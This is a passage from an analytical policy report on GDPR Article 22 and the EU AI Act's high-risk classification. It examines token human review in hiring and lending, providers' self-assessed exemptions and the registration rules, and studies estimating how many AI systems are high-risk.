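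The Act also writes the regulators' test into law. A decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it, and an organisation judging this must consider how far the decision relies on profiling. Ministers can specify by regulation what counts as meaningful. They could, for example, exclude review by someone who has no power to change the result.

The British rules make it less burdensome for the lender with 4,000 refusals to accept that it is covered. It can automate every ordinary refusal and review only the 200 that applicants contest, without having to show that automation was necessary or that anyone consented. That removes one reason to employ a token reviewer. But the lender still has to send notices and handle challenges, which it would avoid by describing its clerk's ten-second check as meaningful involvement.

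## What do organisations do about Article 22 in practice?

In 2025 the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), questioned 37 employers about hiring. Most thought that people made their hiring decisions with some help from software, but the ICO concluded that 16 of the 37 were probably letting software decide. Its work is unusually useful because it compares organisations' view of their own position with an outsider's, while privacy notices and replies to customers give only the organisation's view.

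### Thirty-seven employers and their recruiters

The ICO's *Recruitment rewired* (2026) reports the results. ICO staff looked for likely users of automated recruitment tools, partly by reading customer stories on more than ten vendors' websites, and checked careers pages and privacy notices for signs of automated decisions. They then chose employers that covered a range of sectors, vendors and hiring stages. They met 16 by video and corresponded with the other 21, according to the report's *Introduction*. Some employers demonstrated their software, and the ICO also read privacy notices, risk assessments and records of data processing. Taking part was voluntary, but the ICO kept the right to act on serious breaches, which gave employers a reason to describe their reviewers favourably.

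The 16 make up 43 per cent of the group. That figure can't be applied to British employers in general, because the ICO picked firms that seemed likely to automate, and it isn't the share that misjudged their position. The counts alone do not show that any employer was wrong, since "most" of 37 could mean as few as 19, and the ICO saw no clear evidence of solely automated decisions at 21. But in its commentary, the ICO describes employers that lacked the required safeguards because they did not think they made automated decisions, although the ICO thought they did. It does not say how many of the 16 were in this position. The coverage rate among the 16 would be 25 per cent if 12 of them had thought themselves outside the rules, and 75 per cent if 4 had.

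The ICO's doubts were mostly about rejected candidates. Employers said that hiring managers looked at the scores on a dashboard and chose by hand who went through. *Meaningful human involvement*, the ICO's chapter on these reviews, reports frequent evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of people near the bottom. In one case study, the software marks candidates red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review everyone, but concentrates on the green candidates and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats these rejections as solely automated, even though the manager clicked the button.

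Reading every file would use up much of the time that the software saves. In an ICO example, a company receives about 10,000 applications for 100 apprentice and graduate roles. At five minutes each, reviewing them all would take 833 hours, or about 21 working weeks for one recruiter. Reading only the 500 highest scorers would take 42 hours, but nobody would review the other 9,500.

The ICO considers that some automatic rejections involve no "decision" for the law to cover. Its *Key findings* describe yes-or-no questions at the start of an application, such as whether the applicant may work in the UK or has a required qualification. The software filters out anyone who gives the wrong answer, which in the ICO's view enforces a fixed rule without evaluating anybody. This reasoning makes sense for the right to work but is less convincing for skills, because an employer could turn a preference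 for three years' experience into a yes-or-no question and reject thousands of people without any of the safeguards.

Recruiters may be more candid in a survey than with a regulator. The ICO cites a survey by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37 per cent of 1,000 UK HR and recruitment professionals said they fully automated rejections. Some may have meant only rejections based on yes-or-no questions, so the figure does not show how many broke the rules.

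The ICO had approached the same problem from the vendors' side in *AI tools in recruitment* (2024), a report on audits the vendors had agreed to. It made almost 300 recommendations, and the ICO says the companies accepted all of them at least in part. Many of the vendors had not designed or marketed their scores for making decisions. The ICO warned that employers could still use them that way, but auditing the vendors could not show whether employers did.

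### What organisations disclose

Counting the organisations that disclose solely automated decisions in their privacy notices would be easy, but it would miss those that have wrongly decided they make none. The ICO found that employers who made this mistake therefore did not fully inform candidates about automated decisions.

An organisation can also describe more automated decision-making in its privacy notice than it later acknowledges. *Please understand we cannot provide further information* (Wulf and Seizov, 2022) gives an example from the Uber drivers' case in Amsterdam. Uber's privacy statement indicated that software alone cancelled drivers' contracts for fraud, but Uber told the court that this was not true in the EU or the UK.

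Around 2020, Wulf and Seizov also used the GDPR's right of access to ask 100 companies and public bodies about their use of AI, algorithms and automated decisions. All operated in Germany, and the researchers or their colleagues already had accounts or other dealings with them, so the sample does not represent the economy. Sixty-six reported some automated processing, which could be as little as website cookies, but only 17 of the 66 reported automated decision-making. Thirty-one organisations said they did not use automated decision-making, and six gave no clear answer.

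These answers do not match the scope of Article 22. Ryanair reported its seating algorithm, which keeps the aircraft balanced, as automated decision-making, but a seat assignment hardly affects a passenger as seriously as a refused loan. Yet 22 organisations reported automated credit checks, so at least five of them did not describe these checks as automated decision-making, a position that was easier to defend before the SCHUFA judgment.

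Similar companies also gave different answers. British Airways and Delta reported no automated processing, while Finnair said it sorted customers into segments by travel history. Lufthansa reported automatic checks for creditworthiness and stolen cards. Wulf and Seizov think the airlines probably do much the same things, and suspect that the industry lacks a common standard for reporting them.

Another explanation is that the person replying did not know whether the company makes automated decisions. Customer service staff answered 37 of the requests and privacy officers answered 31. A customer service agent who writes that the company makes no such decisions may never have asked how its fraud checks work. A researcher can then learn little from the reply about what the company's lawyers think, and less about what its software does.

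Many access requests do not produce a usable answer. *Digital Omnibus reality check* (2026), by the privacy campaign group noyb, reviews the group's own requests and reports that 16.5 per cent received a satisfactory reply, 53.7 per cent an incomplete one and the rest none. CADE Project's *NOYB analysis finds most data access requests under GDPR not properly handled* gives the number of cases as 121, which works out at 20 satisfactory replies, 65 incomplete ones and 36 requests with no reply. A campaign group doesn't choose its targets at random, and these requests concerned personal data in general. Still, a researcher who hopes to count automated decisions through access requests should expect large gaps.

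### Do reviewers catch the software's mistakes?

An organisation can sincerely but wrongly believe that its reviewers make the decisions. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that require human oversight. He argued that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require, and that the policies therefore make faulty algorithms seem legitimate. He would require an agency to produce evidence that its form of oversight works before relying on it.

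Lazcoz and de Hert (2022), in *Humans in the GDPR and AIA governance of automated and algorithmic systems*, share much of this worry. Reviewers are prone to automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine, and they often work under pressure with a ranking whose reasoning they cannot question. Lazcoz and de Hert still want to keep the reviewers, but manage them better. Because the GDPR obliges organisations to demonstrate compliance, they propose that each organisation use its data protection impact assessment to keep checking whether human review is meaningful. But some British employers had not completed an assessment before they started processing data, and many of the assessments the ICO read did not meet the minimum requirements.

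A recent experiment supports Green. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson and colleagues tested how simulated AI recommendations affected 528 people's choices between job applicants. Without recommendations, or with unbiased ones, participants chose applicants of different races at equal rates. When the recommendations favoured one race, participants favoured it too, up to 90 per cent of the time. No real job depended on these choices, so recruiters might take more care than the participants did, though they also have less time.

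Evidence from real workplaces is less one-sided. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a child-abuse hotline in Pennsylvania where a technical fault had made the software show staff some wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the right ones, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to overrule the software. They could also check the score against the caller's account of what had happened, while a manager who sees only a red mark has no such information.

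Reviewers who disagree with the software do not necessarily improve its decisions. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied 15 firms that had introduced a job test for low-skilled service work. The more often managers seemed to hire against the test's advice, the worse their hires were, judged by how long the workers stayed. Even bad decisions by these managers would fall outside Article 22, because a person made them.

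### Why a low override rate does not prove rubber-stamping

Counting how often a reviewer overrules the software is the obvious way to check her, but it doesn't show whether she reads the files. Suppose a savings bank's software refuses 1,000 loan applicants, and 20 of the refusals are mistakes that a careful reader could find in the file. One clerk reads every file. She reverses 16 of the 20 mistaken refusals and, by mistake, 4 of the 980 correct ones, which gives her an override rate of 2 per cent. Another clerk reads nothing and gets the same rate by reversing 20 refusals at random so that her record shows some disagreement.

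| | Clerk who reads the files | Clerk who does not |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals reversed, out of 20 | 16 | 0 or 1, most likely |
| Override rate | 2% | 2% |
| Time per file | 10 minutes | 10 seconds |
| Planted errors caught, out of 50 | About 40 | About 1 |

The first clerk rarely disagrees because the software is rarely wrong. If the software had made 200 mistakes instead of 20, she would have reversed about 163 refusals with the same care, and an override rate of 2 per cent would then be alarming. So the override rate means little unless the bank knows how accurate the software is. The bank seldom knows this, because it can't see whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

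The easiest further evidence to collect is the time spent on each case. At ten minutes per file, the first clerk needs about 167 hours for the 1,000 files, while the second, at ten seconds per file, needs less than 3. Ten seconds is too short to read a loan file, but a record of ten minutes proves only that the file was open for that long. A log of the documents the clerk opened is better evidence, particularly if it shows that she looked at the applicant's payslips before she confirmed that his income was too low. If the system shows her only the score, she cannot have reviewed the case properly, however long she took.

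Planted errors are the clearest way to tell the two clerks apart. The bank mixes in 50 made-up applications that the software has refused because of an obvious mistake, such as an income with a digit missing. The first clerk should catch about 40 of them and the second about one. Even ten planted files would usually be enough, because a clerk who reverses 2 per cent of refusals at random has an 82 per cent chance of catching none. The test is harder to run in hiring, where people can reasonably disagree about who deserves an interview, but an employer could still plant a file in which the software has missed a qualification the applicant clearly has.

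A high override rate can also mislead. Suppose a hiring tool marks 200 of 1,000 candidates green and 800 red. The manager reads the 200 green files, turns down 80 of them, and rejects all the red candidates at a glance. The manager has overruled the tool in 8 per cent of cases, four times as often as either clerk. But nobody has considered the 800 red candidates, and on the ICO's reading their rejections are solely automated. An inspector therefore needs separate override rates for the people the software recommends and the people it rejects.

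### Why nobody has counted the wrong exclusions

None of these studies measures how many decisions organisations wrongly treat as outside Article 22. The ICO's exercise comes closest, but it counted employers rather than decisions, and it did not study what happened to candidates.

The people affected by a decision can seldom check an organisation's judgement that Article 22 does not apply. Lazcoz and de Hert point out that the GDPR gives them no right to learn about the human reviewer whose involvement takes a decision outside the article. The result is null compliance, as in New York, where outsiders cannot tell whether an organisation is breaking the law or falls outside it. Many people do not even suspect that software was involved. In Wulf and Seizov's survey of 835 people in Britain, 56 per cent did not know whether an algorithm had ever made a decision about them, and 90 per cent had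 never used their right of access.

Researchers would also have to classify individual decisions. Article 22 can apply to one applicant and not to another for the same job, because a manager skipped the first applicant's file and read the second's. Judged by a written policy that requires full review, like the training in the ICO's case study, both decisions would fall outside Article 22. The difference would appear only in the logs, which the firm holds if anyone does.

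Even with the logs, researchers would have to decide how much review is enough. They could disagree about whether a manager who spends 40 seconds on each file is reviewing it meaningfully or rubber-stamping it, and no court or regulator has set a minimum. A regulator could at least obtain logs from randomly chosen employers and publish the results under several definitions of meaningful review. The ICO relied on volunteers from a list of likely users, and describes its work as "voluntary engagement, not an audit or investigation".

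## How does a provider decide that its system is not high-risk under the EU AI Act?

A provider cannot take a system out of the AI Act's high-risk class by having a person make the decision, although an organisation can take a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR that way. The Act classifies a listed system by the purpose its provider intends for it, and the European Commission explains in its draft guidelines of 19 May 2026 that human involvement does not change that purpose. The Act also requires human oversight of high-risk systems.

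The provider also decides for all its customers. In New York, the bank, the retailer and the insurer each judge whether the law covers their own use of the résumé-ranking program. In the EU, the vendor would classify the program before selling it, and the classification would not depend on how much weight each employer later gave the ranking. A mistake would affect every employer that buys the program and everyone who applies to them.

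The provider has to work out whether its product is an AI system at all, whether its purpose is on the list in Annex III, whether it meets one of the four conditions of the Article 6(3) exemption, and whether it profiles people, which rules the exemption out. (Systems that are high-risk because of the product they belong to, such as a medical device, cannot use the exemption.)

### An AI system with a listed purpose

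The Act defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. Its preamble excludes software that only carries out rules people have written, so the Act doesn't cover a program that scores people using points set by hand by personnel staff. New York's law doesn't cover such a program either.

Annex III lists uses in eight areas, including employment, education and law enforcement. A system used in one of these areas is high-risk only if its purpose is one of the listed uses. For hiring, the list covers systems intended for recruiting or selecting people, in particular for placing targeted job advertisements, analysing and filtering applications, and evaluating candidates.

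The European Commission reads these words broadly. A system evaluates candidates if it "appreciably influences the decision-making process", even when it does not decide who gets the job. The retailer's ranking, which counts for a third of the decision, and the insurer's, which counts for 45 per cent, would easily meet that test, although New York's rule exempts both.

A provider can try to keep its product off the Annex III list of high-risk uses by disclaiming those uses. Suppose a company sells an office assistant that summarises documents, drafts emails and compares CVs. Its terms of service forbid using the assistant for recruitment, but its website describes a customer whose personnel department halved its shortlisting time with it. The disclaimer alone would not keep the assistant off the list, and the European Commission wants the provider to state any limits clearly and concretely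 in all its material. If the company removes the customer story and excludes recruitment everywhere, the assistant falls outside Annex III, even though it compares CVs as well as before.

An employer that uses the assistant to rank applicants anyway may become its provider in law, because it has changed the system's purpose. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) requires the original provider to give the new one technical documentation, information about known limitations and access for testing, unless the original provider clearly specified that nobody was to turn its system into a high-risk one. In that case, the employer could owe the full set of duties for software it did not build, without the documents it needs to meet them.

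The draft guidelines also leave it unclear whether some purposes are listed. The listed credit-scoring use covers only natural persons. The European Commission counts sole traders as natural persons in their business dealings, but its example excludes a system that scores the owner of an unincorporated business using only business data. A vendor of lending software could cite either passage when deciding whether its system is listed.

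### Four conditions and a bar

A provider can exempt a system that has a listed purpose by showing that the system meets one of four conditions. The examples in the table come from the draft guidelines.

| Condition | Likely to meet it | Unlikely to meet it |
|---|---|---|
| The system performs a narrow procedural task | Sorts school applications by the grade applied for | Labels documents as useful or less useful |
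| It improves the result of a completed human activity | Flags contradictions in a finished piece of work | Proposes a substantially different answer |
| It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them | Compares officials' completed eligibility checks, for a person to review | Proposes outcomes in live cases |
| It performs a preparatory task | Finds the relevant legal provisions for an official | Recommends how to decide the case |

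The provider does not have to assess separately whether the system could cause significant harm. The European Commission accepts that an exempt system may still pose some risk, but wants providers to interpret the conditions narrowly and exempt only systems that do not materially influence decisions. An authority can therefore check a classification more easily, by looking at what the system does without estimating how much harm it might cause.

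Human review can help show that a task is only preparatory, and the third condition requires a person to properly review the system's findings before they change a completed decision. But a provider cannot exempt a system simply by telling customers to have a person approve its output.

A provider also cannot avoid the high-risk class by splitting up a product. It might divide a CV-ranking program into one module that reads CVs, another that scores them and a third that sorts the scores, then claim that the first and third perform narrow procedural tasks. The draft guidelines treat modules as a single system if together they materially influence decisions about individuals.

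A system with a listed purpose is always high-risk if it profiles people. Profiling, a term the Act takes from the GDPR, means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as performance at work, reliability or health. Sorting people by age or height is not necessarily profiling, because it can be done without judging or predicting anything about them.

Hiring software can profile recruiters as well as applicants. In one of the European Commission's examples, an employer uses software to find hiring decisions that depart from its usual pattern. This could meet the third condition, but the software also evaluates the personal characteristics of the recruiters who conducted the interviews, so the provider cannot use the exemption. The same reasoning casts doubt on an example in the Act's preamble, a system that looks for anomalies in a teacher's grading.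 It is hard to see how such a system could check a teacher's marks without evaluating the teacher's work.

### Two versions of a recruitment tool

Suppose a vendor sells CV software in two versions. The basic version converts CVs from different file formats into a single layout, with education and employment history always in the same place. The full version compares each CV with the job description and ranks the applicants by how well they match it.

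| Question | Version that reformats CVs | Version that ranks applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Is it an AI system? | Yes, if it has learned to recognise the parts of a CV | Yes, if it has learned what a good match looks like |
| Does it have a listed purpose? | Arguable | Yes |
| Does it meet a condition for exemption? | Probably, as a preparatory task | No |
| Does it profile people? | No | Yes |
| Result | Exempt, or not on the list at all | High-risk |

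The version that ranks applicants is clearly high-risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives CV-sorting software as an example of high-risk AI, and the draft guidelines classify a very similar product as high-risk even though recruiters can overrule its rankings. The ranking version also fails the test for exemption on two grounds, because ranking is more than a procedural or preparatory task and estimating someone's suitability for a job is profiling. Much of the software that employers most want to exempt evaluates applicants in this way, which is consistent with the view in McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* that the exemption offers them "limited relief".

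The reformatting version is harder to classify because the draft guidelines support two classifications. In the passage on analysing applications, the European Commission says that converting file formats may be a preparatory task, in which case the system would have a listed purpose but qualify for the exemption. In the next passage, on evaluating candidates, the Commission says that software that only presents facts, such as an unaltered employment history, may not have a listed purpose at all. The vendor avoids the high-risk duties either way, but it has to write an assessment and register the product only if it relies on the exemption.

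The vendor could also gradually turn the reformatting version into one that ranks applicants. It might first highlight the skills that the job description mentions, then count the highlights, and then let recruiters sort applicants by the count. Each addition looks minor, but the last produces a ranking. The Commission makes a similar distinction for software that writes job descriptions. It would exempt a tool that writes up a recruiter's list of tasks and qualifications, but not one that selects the qualifications and then evaluates applicants against them.

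Even reformatting can harm an applicant. If the software cannot read a two-column CV and leaves out a nursing qualification, a recruiter who searches for nurses will not find that applicant. The exemption rests on the assumption that such errors are rare enough, or easy enough for a recruiter to notice, that the burden of the high-risk duties would outweigh their benefit. That assumption seems reasonable for most file conversion, but neither the vendor nor an authority has to test it.

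### What an exempt provider has to do

A provider that claims the exemption must write down its assessment before selling the system. Under the draft guidelines, the assessment describes the system's intended purpose and explains why that purpose is on the list, which condition the system meets and why, and why the system does not profile anyone. The European Commission does not ask for test results or figures on how customers use the system, so the assessment could be a couple of pages of argument. The provider must hand it over whenever a market surveillance authority asks.

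The provider must also register itself and the system in an EU database, which the Commission encourages customers to check before they buy. Customers have good reason to check, because an exemption also releases them, as deployers, from their high-risk duties. For example, an employer must tell applicants if it uses a high-risk system to help choose between them, but the high-risk rules don't require this if the system is exempt. A wrong exemption can therefore leave applicants unaware that software has assessed them.

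### Leaving one step earlier

A provider that decides its system's purpose is not on the list has neither duty, so the database will include providers that claimed the exemption but not those that decided they did not need it.

Registering a system as exempt makes a check more likely, so a provider with a doubtful case has a reason to claim instead that its system has no listed purpose. Suppose a vendor thinks a check would have a 50 per cent chance of finding its product high-risk, and expects to lose €1 million if that happened. If it registers the product as exempt, it puts the chance of a check at 5 per cent, so its expected loss is €25,000. If it claims that the product has no listed purpose and registers nothing, the chance falls to 1 per cent and the expected loss to €5,000. Both losses are below the €200,000 that the high-risk duties would cost.

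The vendor of a ranking program could not defend that claim for long. The claim is more plausible for products whose place on the list is in doubt, such as the CV reformatter, the credit score for sole traders, or the AI agent for on-the-job training discussed in *Regulating AI Agents*. An honest provider might take either route with such a product, so even a complete database would miss some of the systems an authority would most like to examine.

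There is a practical reason not to make providers register every conclusion that a system has no listed purpose. Almost no software has a listed purpose, so the duty would cover products such as spam filters and video games. The authorities would receive an enormous number of entries and learn very little from most of them.

### How the exemption became law

The Commission's original 2021 proposal treated every system with a use listed in Annex III as high-risk, with no exemption. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a short history and timeline from its research service, describes the proposal as distinguishing between unacceptable, high and limited risk. Providers already had to assess applicability themselves, but they only had to decide whether their system's purpose was on the Annex III list.

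A list without exceptions is easy to apply, but it can impose heavy duties on the providers of trivial tools. Software that finds duplicate job applications might have needed the same risk management and documentation as software that rejects applicants. In December 2022 the member states proposed excluding systems whose output was "purely accessory" to a decision.

Parliament also wanted an exception, but subject to review by a national authority. Under its amendments of June 2023, a provider that thought its listed system posed no significant risk would have had to send the authority a reasoned notification. The authority would have had three months to object. A provider that misclassified its system and started selling it before the three months were up could have been fined.

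Parliament's plan to require notification would have put each claim in front of someone whose job was to question it. If an authority received 2,000 notifications a year and spent two working days on each, it would need about 18 full-time staff for this work. An authority with three people would have let most notifications pass without reading them properly, although it would still have had the providers' reasons on file. The plan also required notification only from providers that accepted they had a listed use, so a provider could still have avoided notifying by deciding that its system had no such use.

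The Act as adopted in 2024 kept the exception but dropped the notification. Instead, the provider must document its assessment and register the system in the database, so an authority can review the provider's claim after the system goes on sale but does not have to review any claims beforehand.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed to end registration for exempt systems and keep only the written assessment. It argued that providers should not have to register systems that pose no significant risk. The Commission thereby assumes that the provider's conclusion is correct, although registration is meant to let others question it. The European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor objected in a joint opinion of 20 January 2026. They argued that without registration providers would be less accountable and more tempted to claim the exemption without good grounds.

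Ending registration would probably have saved providers little money, since they have to write the assessment anyway and copying part of it into a form takes little extra work. The greater benefit to providers would have been less legal exposure, because competitors, journalists and rejected applicants could no longer have found and challenged a provider's claim that its system is not high-risk.

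### A shorter entry in the database

Parliament and the member states kept registration but cut what a provider has to enter, by deleting points 7 and 9 from the part of Annex VIII that lists the contents of an entry. In the preamble to the amending regulation, they call registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability" and give lower costs as the reason for simplifying it.

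| What the entry contains | Original 2024 Act | Since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Contact details of the provider and anyone acting for it | Yes | Yes |
| Name of the system | Yes | Yes |
| Intended purpose | Yes | Yes |
| Condition on which the provider relies | Yes | Yes |
| Short summary of the grounds for the exemption | Yes | No |
| Status, such as on sale or recalled | Yes | Yes |
| Member states where the system is available | Yes | No |

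The summary of grounds was the most useful item for an outsider. Suppose the vendor of the ranking program registers it as a system that "organises applications for recruiters" and claims that this is a preparatory task. The entry for a harmless CV reformatter could be identical. If the vendor had to summarise its grounds, it would have to either explain why ranking applicants does not count as evaluating them or publish a misleading summary that omits the ranking.

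The list of member states mattered more to the authorities. Without it, an official in Portugal who wants to check the exempt recruitment tools on sale there cannot filter the database for them and has to identify them some other way.

An authority can still ask for the full assessment, but a rejected applicant or a journalist cannot. Under the amended Act, equality bodies and others that enforce fundamental rights can obtain documents through the market surveillance authority, which must request them from the provider if necessary. Entries about policing, migration and border control go into a non-public part of the database, so outsiders will learn least about the exemptions with some of the most serious consequences.

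### Review under Article 80

When an authority re-examines an exemption under Article 80, it checks the system against the Article 6(3) conditions and the Commission's guidelines. If it orders the provider to comply, it can set a deadline. A provider that misses the deadline faces a fine, and the authority can restrict the system or take it off the market.

Only providers that meant to escape the requirements can be fined for the misclassification itself. A provider that made an honest mistake has to start complying, and pays no fine if it does so in time. This is fair to a provider that misread a difficult rule, but it also protects one that prepared a respectable argument for a classification it did not believe. A well-written assessment is evidence of good faith, so it lowers the penalty, F, in the earlier calculation. The assessment can also count against the provider, for example if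 it describes a ranking program as a filing system while the sales brochure promises "your five best candidates".

A provider that breaches its high-risk duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, the maximum is the lower of the two. The European Union has extended this rule to small mid-caps, the next size up, so the maximum for a small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million falls from €15 million to €3 million.

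Article 80 covers only systems that a provider has exempted under Article 6(3). If a vendor has instead said that its ranking program has no listed purpose, an authority must use its general powers to police products on the market. Those powers are strong enough to deal with the vendor, but under Article 80 authorities should make particular use of the database when they check exemptions, and this program will not be in it.

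For some systems, the reviewer is the AI Office, a department of the Commission. The amended Act makes it solely responsible for most systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company or group developed both. For example, if a chatbot's maker also sells a recruitment tool built on the same model, a national authority with doubts about the tool must send the AI Office a reasoned request. The AI Office then has up to four months to say whether it will act.

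### Late guidance and a later deadline

The European Commission missed its 2 February 2026 deadline for publishing guidelines on classification, which fell six months before the high-risk duties were due to begin. A spokesperson attributed the delay to the need to consider more feedback, according to *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The Commission says its draft of 19 May is meant to help providers, deployers and authorities decide whether a system is high-risk. The draft describes the exemption as depending on "a self-assessment by the provider".

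Secure Privacy, a company that sells compliance software, reports that the Commission extended the consultation on the draft from 23 June to 23 July and promised the final version by the end of 2026. The final version does not appear to be out as of early December. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), which covers developments up to 24 November, does not list it, though it does list a draft template for the fundamental rights assessment that some deployers must carry out. The contradictory passages on CV software and sole traders may therefore still change.

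Providers don't have to document an exemption until 2 December 2027, because Article 6 is among the provisions postponed by the amending regulation. The regulation delayed the rules for the uses in Annex III by 16 months, from 2 August 2026. The European Union attributes the delay to the late arrival of technical standards, guidance and national authorities. More than 110 European businesses had lobbied for a two-year pause, IAPP reports.

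The new date creates another way to stay outside the high-risk rules. They apply to a system that was on the market before 2 December 2027 only if its design changes significantly after that. A system counts as being on the market once the provider has sold the first unit of that type and model, so a vendor that launches a ranking program in November 2027 can keep selling it to new private employers for years without meeting the high-risk requirements. (Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.) Recruitment software changes often, and the vendor will be the first to judge whether an update is significant. It might treat retraining as routine maintenance, even if the new model ranks the same applicants in a different order.

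## How do firms classify their systems under the EU AI Act?

No provider has yet had to classify a system under the AI Act's high-risk rules, because those rules do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Researchers have instead asked start-ups which class they expect to be in, classified systems themselves from written descriptions, and watched engineers try to apply the rules. These studies do not measure compliance, and participants faced no consequences for calling a system high-risk.

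### Estimates of the high-risk share

The European Commission made the first forecast in 2021. In the impact assessment for its original proposal, it expected 5 to 15 per cent of AI applications to be high-risk. Later estimates are higher. The main ones come from appliedAI, a German organisation that promotes business use of AI, and the related non-profit appliedAI Institute for Europe.

appliedAI's *AI Act Impact Survey* (2022) asked 113 start-ups in the EU about the draft law and reported that 33 to 50 per cent of their systems would be high-risk. The range is wide because some firms did not know. According to ActuIA, a French news site, nearly 33 per cent put their system in the high-risk class and another 15 per cent were unsure. Only 65 per cent had been familiar with the law before the survey, so about a third of the firms were applying rules they hardly knew.

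*Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (appliedAI, March 2023) assessed 106 AI systems that companies use in their business functions. It classified 18 per cent as high-risk and 42 per cent as low-risk, and the classification of the other 40 per cent was unclear. The high-risk share could therefore be anywhere from 18 to 58 per cent.

The largest exercise so far is the appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, published in 2026. It used the websites of 628 German AI start-ups to describe 2,451 uses of AI. Five language models voted on the risk class of each use, people reviewed the results, and each start-up received the class of its riskiest use. The study put 142 start-ups in the high-risk class and could not classify 69. It reports a high-risk share of 25.4 per cent, which excludes those 69. Counting them puts the share between 23 and 34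 per cent, depending on how many are high-risk.

| Estimate | What it counted | High-risk | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission, 2021 | AI applications | 5–15% | Not given |
| appliedAI, 2022 | 113 EU start-ups, judging their own systems | About 33% | 15% |
| appliedAI, 2023 | 106 systems in business functions | 18% | 40% |
| appliedAI Institute for Europe, 2026 | 628 German start-ups, by riskiest use | 23% | 11% |

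### Why the estimates differ

The Commission forecast the share of AI applications that would be high-risk, but the appliedAI Institute for Europe counted firms when it concluded that the forecast does not hold for German AI start-ups. The start-ups have about four uses each, and a single high-risk use puts a firm in the high-risk class. If each of the 142 high-risk firms had only one such use, about 6 per cent of the 2,451 uses would be high-risk, which is within the Commission's range. If those firms had an average number of uses and all of those uses were high-risk, the share would be 23 per cent.

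The samples also differ. The start-ups in the institute's sample had to have AI at their core or use it heavily, and many of the high-risk ones work in health, transport or human resources. A forecast for all AI applications also covers many low-risk systems, such as spam filters and stock-control programs.

The studies also applied different versions of the law. The survey and the 2023 study came before the final text, and the appliedAI Institute for Europe acknowledges that its 2023 classifications did not consider the Article 6(3) exemption. The 2026 study used the final Act but also ignored the exemption, because the Commission had not yet published guidance on it. Ignoring the exemption raises the estimate, though perhaps not by enough to explain the gap. About four in ten of the 142 would have to qualify for the exemption to bring the share of high-risk start-ups down to 15 per cent,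 and software that profiles people cannot qualify.

Start-ups answering a survey about a draft law also have a reason to describe it as a burden. Once the duties apply, they will have a reason to conclude that their systems are exempt, and a founder who ticked "high-risk" in 2022 may read the rules differently. The institute cites an estimate, made for the Commission, that a firm with 50 employees would pay €216,000 to €319,000 in the first year to comply for one product.

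### How unclear cases set the range

Suppose a market has 100 systems, of which 20 are clearly high-risk, 40 are clearly not, and 40 are unclear. Providers could declare between 20 and 60 of them high-risk without any provider taking an absurd position.

Now suppose that a court would find 30 of the 40 unclear systems to be high-risk if it reviewed them all. There are then 50 high-risk systems in total. If every provider with an unclear system treats it as not high-risk, the coverage rate is 40 per cent (20 of 50). If they all declare, the rate is 100 per cent, but ten providers do work the law does not require. An outsider who sees 20 declarations cannot tell whether providers have left out 30 high-risk systems or none, because no court has ruled on the unclear ones.

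In the 2023 study, unclear systems outnumbered clearly high-risk ones by more than two to one, so the final count would depend mostly on what their providers chose to do. The 2026 study has far fewer unclear cases, but this does not show that the law has become clearer. Reviewers who disagreed with the models' label discussed the case and picked the "most reasonable" class, which hides some of the doubt. But some of the 69 start-ups were classed as unclear only because their websites left out facts that the firms know.

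### Do trained people agree?

Disagreement among experts helps a provider that wants to avoid a high-risk classification. Suppose six in ten lawyers would call a certain product high-risk. If the provider asks three lawyers picked at random, there is a 78 per cent chance that at least one will say it isn't. If nine in ten lawyers would call it high-risk, the chance falls to 27 per cent. The provider can disregard the other opinions and keep the favourable one on file as evidence of good faith, which is useful even if the opinion turns out to be wrong.

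No published study appears to have asked several lawyers to judge independently whether the same systems are high-risk. The closest is *AIReg-Bench* (2025), which tested how well language models judge compliance with the AI Act and used human judgements for comparison. Six law students, law graduates and qualified lawyers were trained for the task, and three of them reviewed each excerpt of technical documentation. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.651, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The reviewers therefore disagreed about 35 per cent as much as people answering at random. *AIReg-Bench* describes this agreement as moderate and too low for strong conclusions.

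Those reviewers were judging whether a system met the Act's requirements, which assumes that the requirements apply. Classifying a system could be easier, because the Act lists uses, or harder, because the reviewer may have only a sales page to work from. Still, the result suggests that a few hours of training and a shared text are not enough to make lawyers agree.

The 2026 start-up study reports that its models' labels matched the final human ones in 89.6 per cent of cases. This isn't a fair test of agreement, because the two reviewers saw each model's label before judging it, and the label stood if neither objected. The team had also rewritten its instructions after finding that the models mislabelled certain kinds of use, which gave the models an advantage on these cases. The models date from early 2025, and newer ones might do better or worse.

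The models classified 197 start-ups as high-risk. The reviewers moved 55 of them to a lower class and moved none into the high-risk class, which reduced the high-risk share from 35 per cent to 25. This gap arose even though both groups applied the same law to the same descriptions and the reviewers started from the models' classifications.

The appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risk Classification Database* (2024) holds 641 classified systems, grouped by who classified them. Because different people classified different systems, the database can't show how often they would agree on the same one.

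### Engineers with a questionnaire

In many firms, the first person to classify a system will be an engineer or a product manager. In *Self-Service or Not?*, Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026) gave 78 employees of a company with more than 100,000 staff an online questionnaire for determining a system's risk class. The researchers watched 11 of them apply it to real projects, such as software that detects fights on trains from security camera footage. The other 67 used it alone.

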